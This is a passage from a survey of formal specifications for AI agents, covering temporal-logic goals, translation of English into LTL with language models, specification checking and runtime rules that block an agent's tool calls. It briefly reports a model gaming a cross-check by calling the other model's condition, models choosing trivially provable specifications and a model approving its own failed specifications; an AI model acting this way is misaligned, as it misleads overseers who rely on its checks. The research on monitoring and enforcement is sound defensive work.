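The reason is easiest to see with two doors. Suppose the robot is in a hallway with two identical doors, both usually stuck. At each attempt, the door it tries opens with probability p. One leads to the ward and the other to a stairwell, from which the robot cannot return. In a second building, the doors are the other way round. A robot that always tries the correct door is certain to reach the ward in the end. But until a door opens, the robot has no evidence about which building it is in and can only guess. To keep the probability of failure down to δ, it needs at least

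log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

attempts. For δ = 0.1, that is 16 attempts if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the robot doesn't know p, no number of attempts is enough to be sure.

A discounted reward avoids the problem by giving such doors almost no value. With γ = 0.99, a door that opens once in a million attempts is worth only about 0.0001 even if it is the right one, so a wrong guess loses almost no reward.

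Yang and colleagues tested several existing algorithms on an environment like this one, and the algorithms needed more and more samples as p fell. An agent may still learn F w perfectly well in a building where doors open often. What it lacks is a way to tell when it has practised enough. Yang and colleagues sort the ways around their theorem into four groups:

- The designer can use a finitary formula, for instance by adding a deadline.
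- The algorithm can report how far from the best its policy might be. In the worst case the answer is 1, which is no information at all.
- The designer can supply knowledge about the environment, such as the smallest transition probability. A robot that knew p was at least 0.01 could make 459 attempts and be 99% sure of seeing a door open.
- The designer can change what the formula means, for example by adding a parameter that works like a discount factor and gives back the original meaning only in the limit.

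More recent work often offers only the weaker guarantee that the agent's policy approaches the best one if the agent practises forever. According to Chang and Bansal, earlier algorithms with this guarantee had to estimate all the transition probabilities. Their algorithm, Quasar, doesn't need them for tasks of the form "reach the goal". For each pair of state and action, it stores an estimate of the probability of reaching the goal from there. After each step, it moves that estimate towards the highest estimate for the state the agent reached. The goal counts as 1 and every other final state as 0. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, this takes 10,000 numbers, whereas a table of transition probabilities could take 10 million. On a standard set of benchmark problems, a version of Quasar found the best value every time and needed far fewer samples than the best earlier method.

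Quasar's guarantee requires that the agent cannot stay forever among states that are not final. The hospital robot violates this requirement because it can wait at its dock. If waiting leaves the robot where it is, the equation for the value of waiting only requires that value to equal itself, so a number that is too high may satisfy it. A designer can merge each group of non-final states where the agent could stay forever into a single state, but someone has to find these groups first.

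### Agents that follow new formulas

Most of these methods train an agent on one formula, and a nurse with a different request would have to wait for it to learn again. *SpecRLBench* tests whether agents trained on some formulas can follow others they haven't seen. It has 19 variants of its environments, in which agents move between letters on a grid, simulated robots drive or walk among coloured zones, and a robot arm reaches into coloured regions. Some variants have moving zones, limited sight or several robots that must coordinate. One of the test formulas is

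¬green U ((blue ∨ magenta) ∧ (¬green U yellow))

which requires the robot to reach blue or magenta and then yellow, and to stay out of green until it has done so. Another is a patrol that never ends: G F blue ∧ G F green ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta). Neither has a deadline, so Yang and colleagues' theorem rules out a general guarantee for both, and a benchmark can only measure how well agents do in practice.

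The paper compares five methods, which differ mainly in how much of the formula the agent sees. One shows the agent everything that remains to be done, updated after each step. Another shows it only the current subgoal, which turns a long new formula into a series of short tasks of a familiar kind. In all five, the simulator gives the agent the truth value of every proposition at each step, so the agent never has to judge for itself whether it has reached the blue zone.

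## Translating ordinary language into formal specifications

Even if an agent can follow any formula, it is of little use to someone, such as a nurse, who can't write one. Researchers have therefore built programs that translate English into formulas, and most now use language models.

### From a sentence to a formula

Take the instruction "Pick up the medicine, bring it to the ward, and stay out of the surgical corridor." Translating it takes four steps:

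1. Find the phrases that stand for facts about the world and match each to an atomic proposition. Here "pick up the medicine" becomes p (the robot is at the pharmacy), "the ward" becomes w and "the surgical corridor" becomes c.
2. Choose the temporal patterns. Picking something up and then bringing it somewhere is a sequence of visits, and "stay out" is a prohibition.
3. Assemble the formula: F (p ∧ F w) ∧ G ¬c.
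4. Compare it with the formula that the speaker meant.

Pronouns make it harder to find the propositions. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Redirect the asset near 24th avenue. Follow if it leaves there", where "it" is the asset and "there" is the avenue. The choice of pattern can be ambiguous too. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) points out that "every request is followed by a grant" may require the grant in the same step, in the next step or at any later time.

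If an expert has written a reference formula ψ, a computer can compare the translation φ with it by checking whether any trace satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ or ¬φ ∧ ψ. If none does, the two formulas are equivalent. A nurse has no reference formula and has to confirm the translation in some other way.

### Well-formed but wrong

A translation is well-formed if it follows the grammar of the logic, and correct if it is equivalent to the intended formula. F w is a well-formed translation of the instruction above, but it is incorrect because it leaves out the pharmacy and the corridor.

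Language models now rarely make syntax errors when they translate requirements into formal specifications. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six off-the-shelf models 15 requirements from real software documents and collected five translations of each requirement from each model. The share of correct translations ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. Only two errors were in syntax. The most common errors were leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases), defining a proposition badly (29), and writing a formula that can be true when the requirement is violated (23).

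One requirement permitted a manual override except under two conditions, e and h. GPT 5-mini translated it as

G ((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

where a means that automatic control is selected and p that the override is permitted. This looks reasonable, but it only requires permission when neither condition holds. It doesn't forbid the override when one of them does, so a system that always permits the override satisfies the formula. Only 17% of the translations of this requirement were correct.

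### Grammar constraints

A language model writes a formula one token (a word or part of one) at a time, scoring every possible next token. Grammar-constrained decoding removes the tokens that cannot continue a valid formula. After "F (p ∧", for example, the model may write "w" or "¬" but not a closing bracket. In the system that English and colleagues built, this cuts the choice at each step from about 32,000 tokens to at most 20. Before decoding, a separate model labels each word with the number of the proposition it belongs to, so "it" gets the same number as "asset".

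After training on 2,000 examples, the system correctly translated more than 99% of the test sentences in each of three datasets. When English and colleagues left one dataset out of the training, the system scored only 63%, 41% or 21% on it, depending on the dataset. The datasets also contain few distinct formulas. One has 2,130 sentences but only 39 formulas, so a model can do well on it by learning to recognize those 39.

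Andresel and colleagues measured what each part of such a system contributes. They used models small enough to run on a local computer, and 70 requirements. The table shows the results for Mistral-Nemo, a model with 12 billion parameters:

| Set-up | Well-formed | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 51.4% | 31.4% |
| Grammar added to the prompt | 17.1% | 5.7% |
| Grammar in the prompt and enforced during decoding | 85.7% | 27.1% |
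| The same, plus similar examples with their translations | 92.8% | 67.1% |

Enforcing the grammar produced many more valid formulas, but slightly fewer correct ones than the model wrote without help. Stored examples increased the number of correct formulas. They also determined how the system resolved ambiguities. "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" could mean that both are false or that at least one is, and the system chose whichever reading a near-identical stored example had. When Andresel and colleagues changed the stored translation, the output changed too. A hospital could use this to set its own conventions, but it also means that test scores depend on the stored examples. On a set of 36 hard sentences, accuracy was 75% with near-duplicates in the store and 50% without them.

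### Logic checkers and repair

Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, check both the grammar and meaning of the finished formula. Their model first writes a stilted English version, such as "always, if p, then eventually q", which a parser converts into LTL. A logic checker then rejects any formula that either no trace or every trace satisfies, since neither kind can be a sensible requirement. A repair program tries small edits on rejected formulas, such as adding a missing bracket.

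On requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace and medical devices, 86% of the outputs passed every check, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference. More than 70% of the wrong formulas passed the checker. Many had the right symbols but the wrong grouping, such as (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). Only 18.4% of the repaired formulas had the correct meaning. The checker was more useful during training. When Quansah and Bonnah rewarded the model for formulas that passed, its accuracy rose from 18.2% to 27.8%. They also report that their system beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but those models are now far out of date.

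A checker can find more errors when it tests several requirements together. Andresel and colleagues gave their system three requirements that contradict each other: every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. The checker reported a conflict, but the conflict it found came from a translation error. The model had translated "no request shall be granted" as G ¬request, "there is never a request", which contradicts the third requirement. An engineer investigating such a conflict may find a mistake in the requirements, in the translation or in both.

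### Translation by answering questions

In November 2026, Schön and colleagues at ETH Zürich showed that a translator can answer questions with fixed sets of possible answers instead of generating text. For "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", four questions are enough: whether the robot must visit a place, which place to visit, whether it must avoid a place, and which place to avoid. A fixed rule turns the answers into F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2.

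The translator is based on Laya, a freely available classifier that reads a text, a question and the possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer. With 421 million parameters, it is small enough to run on a robot. Schön and colleagues gave each question its own small output network, so the main network processes the instruction only once, however many questions there are.

A fixed list of questions covers only the specification patterns that its author foresaw. For nested instructions, a second version builds the formula from the outside in. Suppose each visit to street 5 bars the robot from parking lot 2 until it next gets to house 4. The translator fills in this formula one level at a time:

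1. G
2. →
3. street_5 and U
4. ¬ and house_4
5. parking_lot_2

The result is G (street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4)). At each open position the model can choose only an operator or a proposition, and at the sixteenth level it can choose only a proposition, so every output is well-formed. But a wrong choice near the top spoils everything below it.

Schön and colleagues tested the translators on three benchmarks. Open APs has 678 instructions for a robot that visits numbered places, carries objects and takes photos. Unseen Patterns has 1,992 sentences whose formulas have structures that don't occur in the training data. Mine Rover, which is new, has 599 commands for a vehicle that inspects an underground mine. For comparison, they ran 20 off-the-shelf language models on a laptop, along with five that they had fine-tuned, meaning trained further, on the same data as their own translators.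 They also ran Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra once each in the cloud, with rules and examples in the prompt but no extra training. The table gives the percentage of translations equivalent to the reference:

| Translator | Open APs | Unseen Patterns | Mine Rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best off-the-shelf local model | 57.5 | 38.0 | 33.7 |
| Best fine-tuned local model | 80.1 | 52.2 | 83.6 |
| Question-answering translator | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.4 |
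| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5 | 73.3 | 96.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 97.2 |

On Mine Rover, the question-answering translator got 4.6% of the commands wrong, compared with 16.4% for the best fine-tuned model. It was also about ten times faster, taking 0.06 seconds per command on the laptop and 1.3 seconds on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. But this benchmark suits the translator well, because the commands use the same 11 families of patterns as its questions, so it can express every formula it needs. A language model also worded the commands, and miners may phrase things differently. On Open APs, where the instructions came from other researchers, the translator only tied with the best fine-tuned model.

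Trained only on the 4,680 training sentences in the Unseen Patterns benchmark, the translator scored 44.1%, and nearly all its errors were in the structure of the formula. Schön and colleagues raised the score to 66.3% by adding about 23,000 generated sentences with more varied structures. Even Claude Opus 5.5 got about a quarter of the benchmark wrong.

### Planning languages

A translation into PDDL, the planning language, has to describe the objects and the initial state as well as the goal. Errors are easy to miss because the planner may still find a plan. If a model translates "get the medicine to the ward" into the goal (robot-at ward), the planner will send the robot without the medicine.

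Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' PDDL translations had the right meaning. They treat this as evidence that specification is the bottleneck in making language-model agents safe. The figures probably come from Planetarium, a benchmark published in 2024. If so, they describe models several generations old and are weak evidence about current models, which do much better on LTL.

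### Specifications for programs

Agents that write software need a different kind of specification, one that states the inputs a program must handle and the correct outputs for each. A verifier can then prove that the program meets the specification, but the proof is of little use if the specification is wrong.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents can write formal specifications. Its benchmark, Verus-SpecBench, has 581 tasks from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions. In each task, the agent reads a problem in English and writes two conditions, one that accepts the valid inputs and one that accepts the correct outputs. It writes them for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. The agent can edit files, run commands and try its draft on three sample cases, with a budget of $2.50 and a time limit of 75 minutes.

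Instead of comparing the result with an expert's specification, Agarwal and colleagues compile it into a program and run it on hidden test cases of four kinds. The table illustrates them with the problem of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list, where the answer is −1 if the number isn't there:

| Test case | The specification should | A specification that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | accept it | Requires each number to be larger than the last, so it rejects lists with repeats |
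| Invalid input | reject it | Checks only the length, so it accepts an unsorted list |
| Correct output | accept it | Rejects −1 |
| Wrong output | reject it | Accepts any position of the number, not just the first |

Many of the cases come from "hacks", inputs that competitors wrote to break each other's solutions that had passed the official tests. A specification counts as correct only if it gives the right answer on every case. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.8% of the tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%. Three open-weight models, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1, solved between 21.5% and 25.5%, and many of their specifications didn't even compile. All six models are older than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so current scores are probably higher.

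Scores depend heavily on the cases that a specification should reject. Without these cases, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6%. The model often failed for reasons other than misunderstanding the problem. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification, and it had solved 153 of them in Python. A program needs only one method that works, whereas a specification has to separate all correct outputs from all incorrect ones.

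### Requirements about several agents

Alternating-time temporal logic, which can express what a group of agents is able to guarantee, adds another source of ambiguity. Suppose a hospital has two robots and the requirement is "every robot can guarantee that it will never enter the surgical corridor". This may mean that each robot can guarantee it alone,

⟨⟨robot1⟩⟩ G ¬c₁ ∧ ⟨⟨robot2⟩⟩ G ¬c₂

or that the two can guarantee it together,

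⟨⟨robot1, robot2⟩⟩ G (¬c₁ ∧ ¬c₂)

where c₁ means that robot 1 is in the corridor. If one robot could push the other through the corridor door, only the joint version might be true.

For *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026), two experts wrote 1,100 requirements with their formulas. When a sentence can be read in two ways, the translator must give both readings. On 218 test sentences, GPT-5.4 with a few examples in its prompt scored 85.6%. An open-weight model with 7 billion parameters scored 84.4% after fine-tuning, up from 46.3% before, so a hospital could get similar accuracy without sending its requirements to an outside company.

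These scores depend on which model judges the translations. The models generate their own names for propositions, and a logic checker treats "discharged" and "patient_discharged" as different even when they mean the same thing. Aruta and colleagues therefore used language models as judges and compared their judgments with those of two experts. The judge that agreed best with the experts, Llama 3.3 70B, produced the scores above. GPT-5.4 was much stricter and accepted only 63.4% of its own translations, mostly because it rejected harmless name changes. A judge can also be too lenient. When Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that had failed their tests.

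### Inferring a formula from demonstrations

Some tasks are easier to show than to describe. Suppose that on three mornings a porter steers the robot from the dock to the pharmacy, then to the ward, and back to the dock. A program could look for a formula that all three traces satisfy, but there are many, including F w, F (p ∧ F w) and a formula that every possible trace satisfies.

Bayesian inference is one way to choose between the formulas. If a formula accepts N traces of the relevant length and the porter is equally likely to demonstrate any of them, each demonstration has probability 1/N. Suppose 200 traces satisfy F w and 50 of those also satisfy F (p ∧ F w). Three demonstrations that satisfy both formulas are then (200/50)³ = 64 times as probable under the stricter one. The program multiplies the probability of the demonstrations under each formula by that formula's prior probability.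 A prior that favours simple formulas keeps the program from choosing one that accepts only the exact runs it was shown.

*Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Ankit Shah and colleagues, 2018) applied a method of this type to formulas that combine prohibitions, things to achieve and orderings. In a simulated task and in setting a real dinner table, the inferred specifications were more than 90% similar to the true ones. The remaining differences can matter, because the program might get the ban on the surgical corridor wrong. Successful demonstrations also don't show why the porter avoided something. If the porter never used the lift because the stairs to the office were closer, the program may conclude that the robot must never use the lift either.

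## Checking that a specification says what was meant

Suppose a nurse asks for medicine, a translator turns the request into F w ∧ G ¬c, and a synthesis program computes a policy guaranteed to satisfy the formula. The robot then drives to the ward carrying nothing, which satisfies the formula because the translation left out the medicine. The synthesis program made no mistake, and further proofs would not have helped, because only the nurse knows that the trip was meant to deliver medicine.

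In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the term "intent gap" for the distance between what a user means and what a program does, and argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right. For example, two users might ask to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. One wants [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number. The other wants [1, 3, 4], which drops every repeated number. A program can be proved to do either, but the proof doesn't show which one the user wanted.

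The available checks therefore either find specifications that nobody could have meant or present a specification in a form that lets the user judge whether it says what they meant.

### Errors that a computer can find alone

Here are two STL requirements, with times in seconds:

- G (r → F[0,60] w): after every order, the robot is at the ward within 60 seconds.
- G (r → G[0,90] d): after every order, the robot stays at its dock for 90 seconds, in case the nurse cancels.

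No robot can do both. A consistency check looks for a trace that satisfies all the requirements without putting the robot in two places at once. Here it finds one, in which nobody ever orders anything. The conflict appears only when the engineer adds F r, "someone places an order at some point". *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) presents a method for such checks and describes doing them efficiently for whole sets of requirements as an important open problem. A consistent specification may still be unrealizable, and synthesis programs report that too.

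The trace without orders satisfies both requirements vacuously, meaning that part of each formula makes no difference to the result. An engineer can test for this with a model checker by replacing that part with "false". If G (r → F w) is true of a model, the engineer also checks G (r → false). If that is true as well, no order ever arrives in the model, perhaps because someone forgot to include the order button, so the original result is no evidence about deliveries.

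Proofs can be vacuous in the same way. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from FaithformBench, which tests programs that translate mathematics into the proof language Lean. If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 45, but the test deliberately gives the answer as 51. One program declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

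But most wrong specifications are neither contradictory nor vacuous. The formula that sends the robot to the ward empty passes all these checks, as did most of the wrong translations in Quansah and Bonnah's tests.

### Soundness and completeness

Finding the other errors takes examples of correct and incorrect behaviour. A specification is sound if it accepts correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, measures both with tests that each pair an input with a correct output. The specification is sound for these tests if it accepts every pair. To measure completeness, a program alters the outputs, for instance by dropping a number from a list, and calculates the share that the specification rejects.

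One of the tasks was to find the elements that two arrays share. GPT-4 had written a specification for it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It required that the result contain nothing twice and that

∀x (x ∈ result → (x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b))

where a and b are the arrays. The researchers who had collected the specification rated it "strong", their highest grade. The table shows what it accepts for the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], and what changes if ↔ ("if and only if") replaces the first arrow:

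| Output | Correct? | With → | With ↔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | yes | accepted | accepted |
| [5, 4] | yes | accepted | accepted |
| [4] | no | accepted | rejected |
| [ ] | no | accepted | rejected |
| [6] | no | rejected | rejected |

The one-way arrow requires every element of the result to be in both arrays, but it doesn't require the result to include every element the arrays share. A program that always returns the empty list therefore satisfies the specification. Lahiri's tool gave the specification a completeness score of 0.6.

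The tool could process 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection, and its scores mostly agreed with the human grades. It also found at least two other "strong" specifications that were too weak. One was for finding the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it required only that no difference exceed the result. For [1, 5, 9] the answer is 8, but the specification would also accept 1,000. In a few other cases the specification was fine and the test was wrong, for example because someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25.

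The same method works for traces. If a program deletes the visit to the pharmacy from a correct delivery run, the formula F w ∧ G ¬c still accepts the altered run, which exposes the missing requirement. But the altered run may be acceptable if the program deletes the return to the dock instead, and only the nurse can judge whether it is. The score also depends on whether the alterations resemble mistakes that people and language models make, and Lahiri's tool made simple random alterations.

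### Formalizing the same text twice

If nobody has examples, two translators can work on the same text separately, and a verifier can compare the results. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tried this on the admission criteria of 96 clinical trials, such as limits on age or blood values. One language model wrote the criteria as a Dafny condition. Another separately wrote a program from the same text, and the verifier checked whether the program always gave the same answer as the condition.

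With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the two agreed on 59% of the documents that allowed a comparison. With the newer GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, they agreed on only 34%, and on 43% they set incompatible limits for the same quantity. Some of this disagreement comes from the design, because Maji told one model to read the text literally and the other to infer limits that the text only implies. For example, the second model might read "adults" as an age limit of 18, while the first sets no limit. The figures therefore don't measure how ambiguous the criteria are, but each disagreement still points to a passage that a person should read.

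Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it looks, since they can misread the text in the same way and their answers may not be independent. In an earlier version of the experiment, Maji gave both models the same list of facts already extracted from the text, and 50 of 52 documents passed on the first attempt. In another run, a weak model passed by having its program call the other model's condition instead of working out the answer itself.

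### Whether people can judge a formula

The most direct check is to show the formula to the people who know what they want. Researchers often claim that people can interpret temporal logic, but *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers that made this claim and none that had tested it on anyone other than their own authors.

Sixty-two adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, judged STL specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. A specification was valid if the agent would win on every path it allowed, by bringing the flag home without running into an opponent. Each participant judged 30 cases, choosing from three answers: the specification is valid, no path satisfies it, or the agent would lose on some path that satisfies it.

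On average, participants judged 45% of the specifications correctly. Half were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer. They were usually right about valid specifications, but usually wrong when a specification allowed a path that could lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many stopped looking once they found one winning path. Writing the formula out in English or drawing it as a decision tree made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but were just as confident when wrong.

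*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up with 55 participants, some of whom had to draw paths before answering. They had to draw three winning paths to call a specification valid, or one losing path to call it invalid. This roughly doubled the time they took but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Overall accuracy was 65%, and guessing between the two possible answers would have given 50%. One participant imagined that the robot was trying to get caught, which is a good way to look for a losing path. Hurley and colleagues suggest that a computer could do this search and show people the runs that satisfy the specification with the smallest robustness, since these may be the edge cases.

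Both experiments used games that participants had only just learned, so engineers may do better in their own field. But the specifications were short compared with those for a real robot.

Some of the difficulty is with the logic itself. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began their study after hearing a roboticist introduce LTL with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They first collected typical errors from 90 students, then tested three more groups on short formulas:

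| Group | Errors in explaining a formula in English | Errors in writing a formula from English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out G. Without it, "every order leads to a visit to the ward" becomes r → F w, which covers only an order at the first step. Some participants wrongly thought that φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") could be true even if ψ never happens, and others that φ has to stop once ψ begins.

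Specialists make such errors too. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later surveyed 24 people at or connected with a research symposium on temporal logic (*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*). About a third of the formulas the participants wrote were wrong, as were about a fifth of their descriptions. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues have since built a tutor around the catalogue of errors (*Eventually, Understanding*, 2026).

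People read formulas better than they write them, so it makes sense to have a language model write the formula and a person review it. But understanding the formula is only part of the review. Siu and colleagues' participants overlooked the losing paths although they could read the rules in English.

### Asking about examples instead

A reviewer who can't judge a rule may still be able to judge a single case. TiCoder, the system that Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built and tested, uses this to clarify requests for programs:

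1. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and picks the test that comes closest to splitting the candidates in half.
3. The user says whether the test is right.
4. TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the answer, and may then ask about another test.

One request was for a function that recognizes sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore. TiCoder might prompt the user to say whether "aa_bb_cc" should count. If the user wants exactly two sequences, they answer no, and TiCoder discards every program that accepts three.

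A nurse could answer questions like this about the hospital robot. The formula F (p ∧ F w) allows the robot to go to the ward, then the pharmacy, then the ward again, while the stricter formula for an ordered visit rules this out. The nurse only has to say whether that trip would be acceptable.

In the experiment, 15 programmers, some from industry and some PhD students, each did three tasks with three different assistants. In each task, the participant had to find the one correct program among five candidates.

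| Assistant | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 40% |
| First asks whether two tests are right | 84% |
| First asks for the correct output of two tests | 64% |

Only the rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. Part of that rise comes from having fewer programs left to compare, which is the purpose of the method. But Fakhoury and colleagues made sure that each test would eliminate one or two programs, and tests in ordinary use may be less helpful.

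The lower score for supplying outputs also suggests that people might approve a wrong output if a yes-or-no question showed them one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0, and everyone who saw that answer confirmed it. When participants had to give the answer themselves, half said 3. If they had approved a test with 3 as the expected output, TiCoder would have discarded every correct program.

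Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder on two large sets of programming problems. Within five questions, the share of problems for which its top-ranked program was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average. In these runs, a reference program stood in for the user and answered every question correctly.

### Reviewing specifications for coding agents

This kind of review matters more now that coding agents can produce proofs easily. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, discuss a recent case in which Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the code of a software kit and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider the bugs real and the method valuable. But the exercise doesn't show that the remaining code is correct, because the model wrote the formal description of the code and the specification as well as the proofs.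 In another study they cite, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics passed Lean's checks, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

One response is to have people review the specification and leave checking the code to the verifier. *PDD Kit* (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026), a prototype from GitHub and Microsoft Research, works this way. An agent reads the existing code, asks the team what the new software should do and records the answers in plain language. Two reviewers must approve the record. The agent then turns what it can into a formal specification for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and tests cover the rest. If the specification contradicts itself, the question goes back to the team. Lavaee and colleagues warn against letting a model choose what its own code must satisfy, because it tends to pick statements that are easy to prove and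 rule out almost nothing. The experiments with STL are a reason to measure whether the reviewers catch more errors, but Lavaee and colleagues haven't yet published such measurements.

Some requirements are never passed to the verifier. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, gives the example of a warning that must be "prominent" on every relevant form. Matsakis has the agent judge whether such requirements are met and save its reasons in a file, with a list of the code and tests it relied on. If anything on the list changes, an automatic check fails and the agent has to judge the requirement again. The check can't assess the quality of the reasons, but another agent or a person can review them later. The agent also has to consult a person before it edits a requirement.

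A valid proof of a sensible specification can still leave open whether the program does what was meant. Between February and April 2026, Kim Morrison, a developer of Lean, and the coding agent Claude Code wrote lean-zip, a file-compression library meant to be secure. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) describes the library's central theorem, that compressing and then decompressing any data below a size limit returns exactly the original. Lean (2026) presents the result as a proof that the code is correct.

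A tester then ran the library 105 million times on generated inputs and found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. The tester did find a way to make the program stop working, in a part that nobody had verified, and a memory error in the software that runs compiled Lean programs (kirancodes.me, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*).

The theorem covers only data that lean-zip has compressed itself, so it doesn't show whether the library can safely handle a malicious file from elsewhere. It also doesn't require compression to make files smaller, so a program that returned its input unchanged when compressing and decompressing would satisfy it.

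## Formal rules for language-model agents

People can check a coding agent's program before they run it, but other language-model agents act directly, for example by changing orders in a shop's database. They act through tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs for the model. The model writes a tool's name and arguments, then reads the result before its next step.

The hospital robot's state consisted of its location, battery charge and load. But a customer can write anything to a shop's agent, so nobody can list the situations the agent may face. Nobody has written a dynamics model for it either, since the model would have to predict how customers react to a refusal. Without a dynamics model, a program can't synthesize a policy or look ahead as a shield does.

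However, the software can observe every tool call. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each call's name, arguments, result and position, and the list of these records is the trace. A program between the model and its tools can also refuse any call, so it can enforce a ban on certain calls without a dynamics model.

### Trigger, condition and response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One of their examples concerns money transfers: if the recipient is not a family member, the agent must ask the user to confirm. In the same format, the rule "verify identity before issuing a refund" could look like this:

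```
rule @verify_before_refund
trigger refund
check !identity_verified
enforce stop
end
```

When the agent is about to call the refund tool, the program evaluates the condition. The exclamation mark means "not", so the rule applies if the agent hasn't verified the customer's identity. The response, "stop", ends the task. This is harsh on a customer whose identity the agent forgot to check. The rule's author could instead have the model reconsider, ask a person or run a fixed action.

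The format has an exact meaning, but most of this rule's content is in "identity_verified", an ordinary Python function that someone has to write. The function can check the whole run so far, so AgentSpec rules can depend on earlier calls. But *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that such checks need custom code, whereas a temporal formula states the order of events directly.

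### The refund rule on two traces

As a formula over a finite trace, the rule is

¬refund W verify

The formula ¬refund W verify has the same form as ¬w W p, the rule that the robot must not be at the ward before it has been to the pharmacy. Here "refund" is true at a step where the agent calls the refund tool, and "verify" is true at a step where the agent calls the identity tool and the tool finds the customer.

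| Step | Compliant trace | Non-compliant trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | search the help pages | search the help pages |
| 1 | verify identity: Ana, found | refund order 88 |
| 2 | refund order 88 | verify identity: Ana, found |

On the first trace, "verify" becomes true at step 1 and no refund comes earlier, so the formula is true. On the second, the refund comes first, so the formula is false despite the later verification. A program that checks calls before they run would add the proposed refund to the trace, find that no continuation satisfies the formula, and refuse the call. If the agent then verifies Ana's identity and tries the refund again, the calls that run form the first trace.

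The rule needs weak until so that it holds in the many conversations that involve no refund. Elkoussy and Perez's language also has a predicate Before(verify, refund), which looks equivalent but is false if either call never happens. An agent that only answered a question about opening hours would violate a rule that required it.

The formula has a gap of its own. If Ana's identity is verified but order 88 belongs to Ben, the formula is still true. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, close this gap for a similar rule, about looking up orders, by letting rules refer to the arguments and results of calls and to the shop's database. Applied to refunds, their rule becomes:

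For every step at which the agent refunds an order, there is an earlier step at which the identity tool returned the order's owner.

This version also covers every refund in a conversation, whereas ¬refund W verify places no restriction on refunds after the first verification.

Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, gives the rules, the trace and the proposed call to a logic solver, which determines whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, the model has to propose something else. They prove that every run that ends normally satisfies the rules, assuming no other process changes the database in the meantime.

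Some rules can't be enforced by checking each call separately. If every refund must be followed by a confirmation email, the agent violates the rule only when the conversation ends before the email is sent. Elkoussy and Perez check such rules on the finished trace. Agent-C checks them when the model tries to finish, and records an error if a required call is still missing.

### When refusing a call comes too late

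Suppose a household agent puts water on to boil and then goes to fetch a parcel. It must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The agent breaks this rule by letting time pass, so refusing its tool calls in the eleventh minute can't prevent a violation.

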